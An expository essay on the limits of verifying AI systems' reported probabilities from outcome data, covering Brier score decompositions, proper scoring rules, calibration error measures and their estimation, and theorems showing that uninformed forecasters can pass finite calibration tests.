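# What outcome data can and cannot verify about an AI system's probabilities

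## What an outcome can show about a probability

Many AI systems report probabilities. A hospital's program may give a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, a lender's may put an applicant's chance of default at 4%, and a language model may add "80% sure" to an answer about history. People usually learn the outcome eventually, such as whether the patient survived, but they never observe the probability itself. Statisticians have long studied how much a collection of outcomes can establish about the probabilities given beforehand, and the question matters to anyone who has to decide whether to trust an AI system's probabilities.

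An *outcome* is what happened in one case, recorded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A *predictor* is a system that maps a description of a case to a probability. A predictor that makes predictions one after another over time, as a weather service does, is usually called a *forecaster*. The *auditor* is whoever checks the predictor, with limited data and computing power and often limited access to the system.

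The *true probability*, written $p^*$, is harder to define. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a party called Nature that picks a probability for each individual and then draws the outcome from it. They allow that Nature might pick only 0s and 1s, in which case the world is deterministic and a prediction of 70% expresses the forecaster's ignorance. Researchers disagree about whether single cases have true probabilities at all. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, examines nine conceptions of probability, from betting odds to the physical tendency of a coin, and still finds the idea of one person's risk deeply problematic. He judges forecasts against outcomes, so he does not have to take a position on whether $p^*$ exists.

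The most common check of that sort is *calibration*. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability v, the event occurs in a fraction v. For example, it should rain on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain. This is a weak requirement. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that a predictor that gives every case the population's average rate is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gives each case its $p^*$. Two calibrated predictors can give different probabilities of rain tomorrow, such as 60% and 30%, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

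### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose an auditor observes 1,000 people, once each, to see whether they have a migraine this month. In world A, every person has a 70% chance of having one. In world B, the 1,000 people are drawn at random from a large population in which 70% were certain to have a migraine and the rest were certain not to. Nothing visible distinguishes the two groups in world B.

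Both worlds should produce about 700 migraines, and they also give each possible person-by-person record the same probability. A record with k migraines has probability $0.7^k \times 0.3^{1000-k}$ in world A, and it has the same probability in world B because picking a person at random from that population is itself a 70–30 draw. So no statistic computed from these records can distinguish the two worlds, even with a larger sample, if each person is seen only once. Yet a predictor that gives everyone a 70% probability is exactly right about each person in world A and wrong about everyone in world B, by 30 points for those who get the migraine and by 70 points for those who don't.

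The random draw matters because if exactly 700 of these 1,000 people were certain cases, the total would be 700 every time. In world A, the total varies with a standard deviation of about 14 and is exactly 700 less than 3% of the time. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) include the draw in their own version, where either every day has a 50% chance of rain or God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time. They conclude that an observer cannot tell which is true from outcomes alone.

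Medical researchers often assume one of the two worlds without noticing. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines a trial in which 1,000 patients try a treatment once and 700 respond. People tend to conclude that the treatment works for 70% of patients, but it could equally work for all patients 70% of the time. A drug-company executive reportedly said that the firm's drugs do not work on most patients. Senn replies that nobody could have known this, because drug companies ran almost no trials that could distinguish the two possibilities.

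Observing each person for another month would distinguish world A from world B. If the months are independent, 49% of people in world A have two migraines, 9% have none and 42% have exactly one. In world B, nobody has exactly one. *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) describes a real trial in which 71 patients each took two doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 to the higher dose only, and 8 to the lower dose only. Those eight are hard to explain if response is a fixed trait, and Senn thinks it most likely that response varied from one occasion to the next.

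A particular death, default or election cannot be repeated. Even when repetition is possible, the first trial can change the next one. Dawid's example is a student who loses confidence with each failed exam, so that every failure makes another more likely. His long-run failure rate includes the effect of those earlier failures, so there is no good reason to treat it as his risk of failing the first exam.

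The auditor could also look for a mark that separates the two kinds of people in world B. If a gene did this, the auditor would split the sample by it, find migraine rates of 100% and 0%, and reject the 70% probability. Real marks separate people only partially, so the auditor would keep adding more, such as age, sex, medical history and diet. But each addition shrinks the group of people who match, until only the person in question is left, and a single outcome doesn't give a useful frequency. Dawid uses the term "deep" risk for the value that the frequencies might settle on as marks are added, and he sees little evidence that they settle on anything.

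### What a score measures

With $p^*$ out of reach, evaluators score predictions against outcomes. For yes-or-no events the standard choice is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a predictor that always says 50% gets 0.25. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, derives the score to expect. If the report is q, the outcome is 1 with probability $p^*$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is

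$$p^*(1-q)^2 + (1-p^*)q^2 = (q-p^*)^2 + p^*(1-p^*).$$

The first term is the predictor's error. The second is noise, which remains even when the reported probability is exactly right. The noise is largest, at 0.25, when $p^*$ is one half, and is zero when $p^*$ is 0 or 1.

A predictor that says 70% for everyone has an average squared loss of 0.21 in both worlds. In world A, the error is zero and the noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In world B, the noise is zero and the average error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An auditor therefore can't tell from a score of 0.21 whether the forecaster is perfect in a noisy world or poor in a predictable one. Gopalan and Hu note that, in general, the squared loss splits into these two parts but we have no way of knowing how large either part is.

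What counts as noise also depends on the information available to the predictor. Suppose that in world B a blood test divides the population into halves with migraine rates of 90% and 50%. A predictor that reports those two rates has an expected score of 0.09 on one half and 0.25 on the other. The average is 0.17, compared with 0.21 without the test. The reduction of 0.04 equals the variance of the two rates around 70%. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the general result that the "irreducible" part of a score is irreducible only relative to the available information.

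A second way of splitting the score uses only quantities the auditor can compute from the record. The auditor groups the cases by reported probability and calculates f, the overall frequency of the event. The Brier score then equals f(1 − f), minus a term for how widely the groups' frequencies spread around f (the *resolution*), plus a term for how far each group's frequency lies from the probability reported for it (the *reliability*). For the blood test, in a large sample, this is about 0.21 − 0.04 + 0. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses this split to measure how much a forecaster improves on a simpler one, such as one who only quotes historical frequencies. Here the improvement is about 19% of the simpler forecaster's score. The calculation doesn't involve $p^*$, so it doesn't show the auditor how much better a better predictor could do.

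Scores are more useful for ranking. Two predictors scored on the same cases face the same noise, which cancels when the auditor subtracts one expected score from the other. The predictor with the smaller average squared distance from $p^*$ therefore has the better expected score. Luck can still reverse the order in a short record. In world A, a predictor that assigns 60% beats one that assigns 70% about 12% of the time over 100 cases, and less than 0.1% of the time over 1,000.

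The cancellation fails when predictions are scored on different cases. Hoessly simulated predictions for smoking and for osteoporosis, using risks modelled on US health-survey data. Exactly correct probabilities for smoking had a median score of 0.168. Osteoporosis predictions that were 10 percentage points too high had a median of 0.064. Lower scores are better, but the osteoporosis score was lower only because the disease was rarer (7% of the sample had it, while 26% smoked). Even on the same cases, the predictor with the better score may not be the one a user wants. If $p^*$ is 10%, a report of 0% has an expected score of 0.10 and a report of 25% has 0.1125, so the predictor that calls the event impossible scores better.

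### Belief and truth

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Many sensible-looking scores lack this property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a forecaster whatever probability she assigned to the outcome that occurred. If she believes a yes-or-no event is 70% likely and says so, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she says 100%, she expects 0.70, so she expects more if she exaggerates. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she expects 0.21 from the honest report and 0.30 from the exaggerated one.

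The expectation in that definition is the forecaster's own. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) states formally that a person minimizes the penalty she expects by quoting the distribution she believes. Someone who believes 90% when $p^*$ is 70% should still report 90%. She expects a score of 0.09, but on average she will get 0.25. The incentive to report her belief also assumes that she wants a good score and has no other use for the forecast. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) quotes an old distinction by Matheson and Winkler between two jobs of a scoring rule, encouraging honest assessments and measuring how good the assessments are. A record of scores is evidence of how good the assessments are, but it is easy to mistake it for evidence that they are honest.

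That step confuses *honesty*, reporting what one believes, with *truthfulness*, saying what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. A model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and it lies if it states something other than its belief, intending that someone accept the statement. So a model can be accurate without being honest, or the reverse. Testing for honesty requires an independent way to find out what the model believes.

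### Refuting a claim and verifying it

To refute a probability claim, an auditor needs a record that would be very unlikely if the claim were true. Verifying the claim is much harder, because the record would have to be very unlikely if the claim were false, and that includes every rival account of the world.

Suppose the claim is that each of the 1,000 people has a 70% chance of a migraine, and only 600 have one. In world A, a total that low would occur less than once in a billion runs, so the auditor can drop the claim. If 700 have one instead, the record fits the claim, but it fits world B equally well, so it gives the auditor no reason to favour either world. Even the total of 600 doesn't prove the claim false. A finite record can strictly contradict only predictions of 0% or 100%, so for any other prediction the auditor has to decide how unlikely a result must be to justify rejecting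 it.

Checking the overall total is only the crudest way to refute a predictor's probabilities. Roth and colleagues describe two others. The auditor can choose any group large enough to measure and compare how often the event happens in it with the predictor's average probability for that group. For example, "70% for everyone" fails in both halves once the blood test separates them. The auditor can also compare the predictor with a rival. If the rival has a lower squared error on new cases, the first predictor was not reporting the true probabilities.

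Passing such checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Dawid calls calibration a minimal "sanity check". Forecasters must be certain, according to their own probabilities, that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, so failure discredits them, but success does not show that they are doing everything right. The imbalance is severe for single cases. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes individual probabilities as unknowable but falsifiable, and *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that no procedure can verify them for a predictor that always gives the same answer to the same case.

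### Six claims about a predictor

Someone who says that an AI system's probabilities are "right" may be making any of these claims, which run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The probabilities are right on average. Events that the system puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.
2. They reflect knowledge of the subject. The system did not get its good record by luck, or by a strategy for passing the auditor's tests.
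3. They are right for each case. This applicant's own risk is 4%, whatever the rate among people with similar files.
4. They withstand every test up to a given cost. Dwork and colleagues call this outcome indistinguishability: no auditor within set limits can tell real outcomes from ones drawn at random using the predictor's own numbers.
5. They are what the system believes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask for more than a match between report and belief. Their honest predictor is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", so the effects that an answer will have play no part in choosing it. It can still be mistaken.
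6. They are right about things that nobody has observed, such as the harm that would follow from an action no one has yet taken. Bengio and colleagues separate the probabilities that a prior and a body of data support from the unknown distribution that actually generates events. A predictor could match the first perfectly and still be wrong about the harm.

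## A classifier scored on a test set: calibration on average

The weakest of the six claims is that a classifier's probabilities are right on average over one population. Auditors usually check this with a test set, which is a random sample of cases from that population whose outcomes the auditors know and the developers did not use in training.

Suppose the classifier gives 0.7 to each of 1,000 test cases. If it is calibrated, the event should occur in close to 70% of them, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/1000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points. As before, a result far from 70% refutes the claim that it is calibrated. But here a result of 70% also supports the claim within a margin, because the population's rate is then probably between 67% and 73%. Four times as many cases would halve the margin, though very rare events need far larger samples. Outcomes can verify a probability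 here because the claim concerns only the group's average, so it holds in both of the migraine worlds.

A classifier with a handful of possible scores is only a little harder. The auditor groups the test cases by score, measures the gap between each score and the event's frequency in that group, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size. This estimates the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. For a predictor f, a case X and an outcome Y, it is

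$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)\,\big|,$$

where the inner expectation is the event's true frequency among cases with the same score. Splitting the sample costs precision. With ten scores and 100 cases each, the standard error at 0.7 rises to 4.6 points. Gaps also count as positive in either direction, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated classifier that used the scores 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often would have a measured ECE of about 3 points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, show that the sample needed for such an estimate grows in proportion to the number of distinct scores, and that a correction from meteorology cuts this to the square root of that number.

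### Scores that never repeat

Most classifiers output scores such as 0.7134926, and hardly any two cases get the same one. Grouping cases by exact score therefore leaves about one case in each group, with an event frequency of 0 or 1, so even a perfect probability of 0.7 looks wrong by 30 or 70 percentage points. Auditors instead sort the scores into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average score in each bin with the event's frequency there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is usually estimated this way. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes ECE as the most common measure of calibration and warns that the result depends on the bins.

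Binning can hide errors. Imagine scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. When the fourth decimal digit of a score is even, the event's true probability is 30 percentage points above the score, and when the digit is odd, it is 30 points below. Every score is off by 30 points, so the ECE is 0.30. But the errors cancel within the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 and within the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, so the binned ECE is zero even with unlimited data. They still cancel if the bins are ten times narrower. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any bins fixed in advance, and a classifier with a continuous range of scores, some pattern of outcomes makes the binned error zero while the true error is at least 0.49.

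They also found a milder version of this in practice. They recalibrated an image classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 ImageNet images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Averaging within a bin can cancel errors but can't increase them, so with enough data binning never overstates the error.

With limited data, using too many bins overstates calibration error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates the effect for a perfectly calibrated classifier whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. On 1,000 cases, its formula gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 4 percentage points with 10 bins and 13 with 100 bins, all of it due to chance.

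The binned ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. Gopalan and Hu consider a classifier that scores half the cases just below 0.5 and the other half just above. The event never occurs in the first group and always occurs in the second. With an even number of equal-width bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the two groups and the binned ECE is nearly 0.5. With an odd number, both groups fall in the same bin and the binned ECE is zero.

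No estimator avoids these problems entirely. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses a proof that resembles the migraine example, with scores in place of people. In one world, the event occurs with the probability that the score states, independently for each case. In the other, a single outcome is drawn for each possible score with that same probability, and every case with that score has that outcome. The classifier is perfectly calibrated in the first world and badly miscalibrated in the second, but an auditor cannot tell the two apart from a sample in which no score repeats. With a million equally likely scores, the auditor needs about 1,200 cases for an even chance of seeing a repeat. If the scores follow a continuous distribution, they never repeat.

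### Measures that a finite sample can estimate

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) look for a measure with both properties. A measure is *testable* if it can be estimated reliably from a finite sample, whatever the population is like, and *actionable* if a small value guarantees that people who act on the scores lose little by trusting them.

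ECE is actionable, meaning that if a user acts whenever the score passes a threshold, no re-mapping of the scores could reduce the expected loss by more than the ECE. But it is testable only for piecewise constant predictors, which output a limited set of values. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a training procedure guarantees a low ECE for every population, then when outcomes are noisy, the predictor it returns almost always outputs one of at most n² values, where n is the sample size. Logistic regression cannot have such a guarantee because its scores form a smooth curve.

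A developer can avoid this problem by rounding the scores. Kumar and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the scores, sort them into B bins, and have the classifier output the curve's average value in each bin. Ignoring constants, this needs about 1/ε² + B cases to reach an error of ε, compared with B/ε² for the older method of outputting each bin's observed frequency. For 100 bins and an error of 0.02, that is 2,600 cases instead of 250,000. The check then applies only to the rounded scores.

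An auditor who cannot change the classifier can measure a weaker property, the *distance to calibration*. This is the average amount by which the scores would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. It is testable but not actionable. Suppose, in an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, that 75% of patients have a disease, and a classifier gives 74% to everyone who has it and 76% to everyone who doesn't. Changing each score by one point, to 75%, would make the classifier perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. But a doctor who treats patients with scores of 75% or above will treat everyone who doesn't have the disease and no one who does.

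Rossellini and colleagues propose *Cutoff Calibration Error* as a compromise:

$$\sup_{\text{intervals } I}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in I\}\big]\Big|.$$

For each interval of scores, the auditor adds up outcome minus score for the cases inside it and divides by the total number of cases. The measure is the largest result, ignoring sign. It detects the doctor's problem and ignores the fourth decimal digit:

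| Example | ECE | Cutoff Calibration Error | Distance to calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors depend on the fourth decimal digit | 0.30 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 74% for the sick, 76% for the healthy | 0.385 | 0.195 | at most 0.01 |

A small Cutoff error guarantees less than a small ECE does. It guarantees only that a user could gain at most twice the Cutoff error from *monotone* re-mappings, which never reverse the order of two scores. Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to monotone re-mappings by pointing out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Correcting the errors in the fourth-digit example could likewise help only a user whose decisions depended on that digit.

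For any population, the margin of error in estimating Cutoff error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The proven bound on this margin is loose, so guaranteeing an estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 200,000 cases. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, whose true Cutoff error is zero, the measured value on 1,000 cases averages about 0.02.

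The choice of measure also affects which recalibration methods an auditor can trust. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from scores to outcomes, provably drives the Cutoff error towards zero as data accumulate. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve, can leave a classifier miscalibrated even with infinite data, because the right correction may not be logistic.

### Calibration testing as a learning problem

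Gopalan and colleagues explain more generally which measures a sample can estimate. They start from the *calibration decision loss*, the most any user could gain by re-mapping the scores before acting on them. The maximum is over all bounded proper scoring rules and all re-mappings in a class the auditor chooses.

A *tester* must reject the classifier when this loss exceeds a level α and accept it when the loss is at most a lower level β, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. Between the two levels, either answer is allowed. *Auditing*, which the paper uses in a narrower sense than usual, is easier. The algorithm must still reject when the loss exceeds α, but it is required to accept only when the ECE is at most β/2.

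The sample size depends on how flexible the re-mappings are. Each re-mapping maps some scores above one half and others below. The *VC dimension* of a class of re-mappings is the size of the largest set of scores for which, given any subset, some re-mapping in the class maps that subset above one half and the rest below. For monotone re-mappings it is 1, because mapping 0.3 above one half means mapping 0.6 above it as well. If the scores mapped above one half can form up to r separate intervals, it is 2r. For a VC dimension of d, Gopalan and colleagues prove that about d/ε² cases are enough to test with a gap of ε between α and β, and that even auditing takes on the order of √d cases.

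Lipschitz re-mappings never increase the difference between two scores, but the VC dimension is still infinite. Such a re-mapping can stay close to one half, rising slightly above it at some scores and dipping slightly below it at others, and so pick out any subset of a fine grid. As a result, no finite sample is enough for an audit, even if the auditor only has to distinguish perfect calibration from a loss above 1/8. The difficulty comes from users with sharp thresholds, for whom a tiny change in a score can reverse a decision. If the users' losses also vary gradually with the score, a finite sample is enough.

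Computing time depends on *agnostic learning*, the task of using labelled examples to find a rule that makes almost as few mistakes as the best rule in a given class, without assuming that any rule in the class is perfect. Gopalan and colleagues show that one can audit the calibration decision loss by running an agnostic learner about 1/ε times. Roughly, the learner looks for scores at which users with a given threshold should have acted differently.

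*V-ECE* (2026) makes a similar connection for ECE itself. To estimate ECE, an auditor only has to learn whether the event's true frequency is above or below each score, not by how much. In the fourth-digit example, the rule "above if the digit is even" recovers the whole error of 0.30. An auditor can learn a rule on half the data and measure the gap it gives on the other half. A large gap refutes calibration, but a small one may mean only that the auditor searched too narrow a class of rules or had too little data.

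### Comparing neighbouring scores

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, *rankECE*, needs no bins. If two cases shared a score Z and had independent outcomes Y and Y′, the expected value of (Y − Z)(Y′ − Z) would be the squared calibration error at that score. Exact repeats are unavailable, so the auditor sorts the cases by score and uses neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_{(i)}-Z_{(i)})(Y_{(i+1)}-Z_{(i+1)}).$$

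The estimator's expected value never exceeds the average squared calibration error, and for any fixed classifier and population it approaches that error as the sample grows. It also misses no more of the error than binning does, apart from a term that shrinks with sample size. It therefore settles the practical question of how many bins to use, but it doesn't overcome the impossibility result, which Chatterjee and Barber themselves restate. If a classifier's scores fill an interval around one half, any estimator of the squared error will be off by at least 0.125 on average in some population, whatever the sample size.

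The method can miss errors that change direction between one sampled score and the next. In the fourth-digit example, the squared error is 0.09, but with 1,000 cases the expected rankECE is only about 0.002, because neighbouring scores are typically two digits apart. With 100,000 cases it is about 0.086. An auditor can't know from the data alone which situation applies. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that no finite sample can verify a limit on how much the event's frequency fluctuates as the score rises, but argues that such a limit is reasonable for a trained classifier, since the event should be more frequent at higher scores. If the frequency never falls as the score rises, Chatterjee and Barber's bound implies that rankECE understates the squared error by at most 3/n.

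Even then, random noise limits what a sample can detect. With 1,000 cases and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, their test at the 5% level rejects calibration when the measured value exceeds about 0.0095, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 points.

Chatterjee and Barber also tried rankECE on four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used a corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference value. RankECE came closer to this value than binning did, and binning with ten bins worked well for two of the models but poorly for the other two. The experiment could not reveal errors that the reference estimate missed.

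### When true probabilities score badly

Developers often choose between models by their measured calibration, but a model that reports the true probabilities can score worse than one that doesn't. Suppose two patients have true risks of 40% and 60%. If a model reports those numbers, each patient forms a group of one, and the expected gap in each group is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the expected measured ECE is 0.48. If a model reports 50% for both, they form a single group. The measured ECE is then 0 when exactly one patient has the event, which happens 52% of the time, and 0.5 otherwise. The average is 0.24, half the expected ECE of the model that reports the true risks.

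A calibration measure is *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected measured error. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that ECE fails this requirement badly on larger samples. If 1,000 true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, reporting them gives a measured ECE of about 0.48, while reporting 50% every time gives about 0.013. Binning reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), chance error with m bins and n cases is on the order of √(m/n) for true probabilities spread across the bins, and 1/√n for a constant prediction.

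The constant has a lower measured error because it gives many cases the same score, and larger groups have smaller chance errors after dividing by group size. Hartline and colleagues remove this advantage with the *averaged two-bin calibration error*. It splits the scores at a random boundary, adds up score minus outcome on each side, and sums the squares of the two totals. It then divides by the square of the number of cases and averages over all possible boundaries. If the scores are true probabilities and the outcomes are independent, the expected value of each squared total is the sum of the variances of the outcomes on that side. The expected error is therefore the same however the cases are grouped.

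For the two patients, the true probabilities now have an expected error of 0.12, as does predicting 50% for both. If the patients are random draws from a population split evenly between the two risks, the true probabilities still have an expected error of 0.12, lower than the 0.125 for the constant prediction. However, the measure closely tracks the distance to calibration, so it assigns almost no error to the scores that misled the doctor. It is also designed for yes-or-no predictions, and the multi-class paper shows that applying a truthful binary measure to a classifier's confidence in its top answer does not preserve truthfulness.

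A forecaster who makes forecasts one after another has more opportunity to misreport, because she sees earlier outcomes before making later forecasts. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) describe a forecaster who knows that a run of days with a 50% chance of rain will be followed by equally long runs of certainly dry and certainly wet days. Suppose each run lasts 100 days and it rains on 54 of the first 100. If she forecasts honestly, her ECE is about 1.3 points. If she instead says 50% on eight of the days she knows will be dry, it rains on 54 of the 108 days to which she gave 50%, and her ECE is zero.

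Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can remove this temptation completely if it also meets the basic requirement of tending to zero for calibrated forecasters but not for miscalibrated ones. Their proof relies on rare histories, such as a long run of days that were all forecast at 50% and all turned out dry. If rain is then certain, a forecaster can repair her record by continuing to say 50%. Such histories become exponentially less likely as they get longer, and the paper constructs measures under which the possible gain from misreporting is correspondingly tiny.

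## A weather forecaster who knows nothing: passing tests without knowledge

A weather forecaster's record, unlike a test set, is not a random sample from one population. She gives a chance of rain each evening and learns the next day whether it rained. She can use everything that has happened so far in her next forecast, and the weather may change in any way. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether any test of her record, even over several years, can show that she knows something about the weather, or whether someone who knows nothing and only wants to pass could do equally well.

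In 1982 Dawid proposed calibration as the standard for such a record. Some experts fall far short of it. Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. A forecaster with no knowledge can be much better calibrated than either group.

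### Why the forecaster has to randomize

The forecaster cannot be sure of passing if she uses a fixed rule that always gives the same forecast after the same history. In 1985 the statistician David Oakes showed that every such rule fails on some sequence of weather, and Dawid gave a different proof. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) writes the example as a formula: it rains on day i if the forecast for that day is below 50%, and otherwise it stays dry. It therefore always rains when the forecast is below 50% and never when it is 50% or higher, so every forecast value she uses differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. Anyone who knows her rule can work out the whole sequence before the first day, so the weather doesn't have to react to her forecasts.

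*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and an imaginary opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather. The forecaster wins if she may randomize her forecasts and loses otherwise. Nature can know her method, her past forecasts and the odds she is using to pick today's forecast, but must choose the weather without knowing which forecast she will draw.

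*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives a simple test that shows why this helps. Each day, the forecaster gets a penalty point if her forecast is on the wrong side of 50% and a credit point otherwise. She fails if, over a long record, penalties exceed credits by more than, say, 5% of the number of days. In Oakes's weather, a forecaster who follows a fixed rule gets a penalty point every day.

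An ignorant forecaster can pass by saying only 25% or 75% and keeping two tallies. L is her penalties minus her credits on days when she said 25%, and H is the same for 75%. A tally counts as zero if credits exceed penalties. When both tallies are positive, she says 25% with probability H/(L + H) and 75% otherwise, so she says 25% more often as her 75% forecasts do worse. When a tally is zero, she makes the forecast it tracks.

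Suppose L is 10 and H is 30, so she says 25% with probability ¾. If it rains, L rises to 11 with probability ¾ or H falls to 29 with probability ¼, so L² + H² changes by +21 or −59, an average of +1. If it stays dry, L falls to 9 or H rises to 31 with the same probabilities, so L² + H² changes by −19 or +61, again an average of +1. Since L² + H² grows by at most 1 a day on average, whatever the weather, the expected excess of penalties after n days is at most √(2n). After 10,000 days that is about 141, or 1.4% of the days, well below the 5% limit.

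Full calibration requires more, because the frequency of rain has to match each forecast on the days she gives it. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that she can achieve this too. Suppose she knew Nature's strategy, including any randomizing in it. Each evening she could work out the chance of rain given the record so far and round it to the nearest 10%. She would say 70% when the chance was between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, the frequency of rain on her 70% days would come within 5 points of that range, so her calibration error would be at most 10 points.

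So she has a good reply to each strategy that Nature might use. If both players have finitely many options and may randomize, von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives her a single randomized strategy that is equally good against all of them. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this step from a reply for each strategy to one reply for all. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result could not be true, and it was published seven years after the first version.

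Hart's proof also shows that a record of N³ days is enough to bring her expected calibration error down to 1/N, whatever the weather. That is 1,000 days for an error of 10 points, 8,000 days (about 22 years) for 5 points, and a million days for 1 point. Her forecasts also have to become finer as the record grows. V'yugin proves that if the forecasts always stay at least Δ apart, the weather can be chosen to keep the average error on one side of 50% at Δ/4 or more, which is 2.5 points for forecasts in steps of 10%.

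A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters when rainy and dry days alternate. One gives 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day, while the other always gives 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies how an expert can serve her own interests while staying calibrated. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, and an umbrella seller knows which days are which. If people carry umbrellas whenever the forecast is at least 50%, she can forecast 50% every day and stay calibrated, and people will carry umbrellas every day instead of half the days.

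### Every finite test has the same weakness

A tester can make the test stricter, but an ignorant forecaster can still pass. Suppose two dry days and two rainy days alternate forever. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, on the odd days alone, and on the even days alone. She fails if the tester looks only at days that follow two dry ones, because it rains on all of them. A tester could add many such *checking rules*, each of which picks out certain days on the basis of the past. But Foster and Vohra's survey reports a theorem that an ignorant forecaster can satisfy any countable list of these rules in the long run, including every rule that a computer could carry out. The theorem guarantees only that her past forecasts will eventually agree with the past weather, so her next forecast may still be worthless.

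Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a far more general result. A *test*, in this literature, takes a record of forecasts and outcomes and either passes or fails the forecaster (unlike a distinguisher, which tries to tell real outcomes from simulated ones). Sandroni assumes two things about it:

- The test gives its verdict after a finite number of days.
- Whatever process generates the weather, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

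He proved that some randomized strategy that requires no knowledge of the weather then passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes.

The proof again uses a game in which Nature chooses a process and the forecaster tries to pass the test. Nature could randomize among processes, for instance by tossing a coin to decide between a wet climate and a dry one, but such a lottery is itself a process, with a definite chance of rain after every history. If Nature announced the lottery, the forecaster could report those chances and pass, because the test has to pass anyone who reports the true chances. She therefore has a good reply to any lottery Nature announces, and a version of the minimax theorem for infinite games implies that she also has a single strategy that works against every process without knowing which one Nature chose.

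The second assumption makes the test so weak. If the verdict comes after one day, the tester can fail almost nobody. When ε is 5%, the tester may fail a forecaster who gave a 3% chance of rain on a day when it rained, but not one who gave a 50% chance, whether or not it rained. A longer record allows more complicated tests but doesn't remove the problem. Choosing the test secretly from a known list with known odds doesn't help either, because a random mixture of tests that pass experts is itself a test that passes experts.

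A proper scoring rule doesn't avoid the theorem either. To pass only forecasters whose score is as good as the noise in the weather allows, the tester would have to know the amount of noise in advance. As in the migraine example, the tester can't learn that from outcomes alone.

### Tests without a deadline

Theorists have looked for tests that are harder to pass without knowledge because they have no deadline. Foster and Vohra describe tests that can fail a forecaster at any time but never formally pass her. No ignorant strategy is sure to survive these tests, but failing an ignorant forecaster can take an extremely long time, depending on her strategy.

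These tests also use hypothetical forecasts, such as what she would have said today if it had rained yesterday. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) showed in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that this is necessary. An ignorant forecaster can pass a test if it uses only the forecasts she actually made and any failure is decided in finite time. Shmaya extended this result to tests that use the entire infinite record, as long as the test is a *Borel* function, a very broad class that includes any test someone would use in practice.

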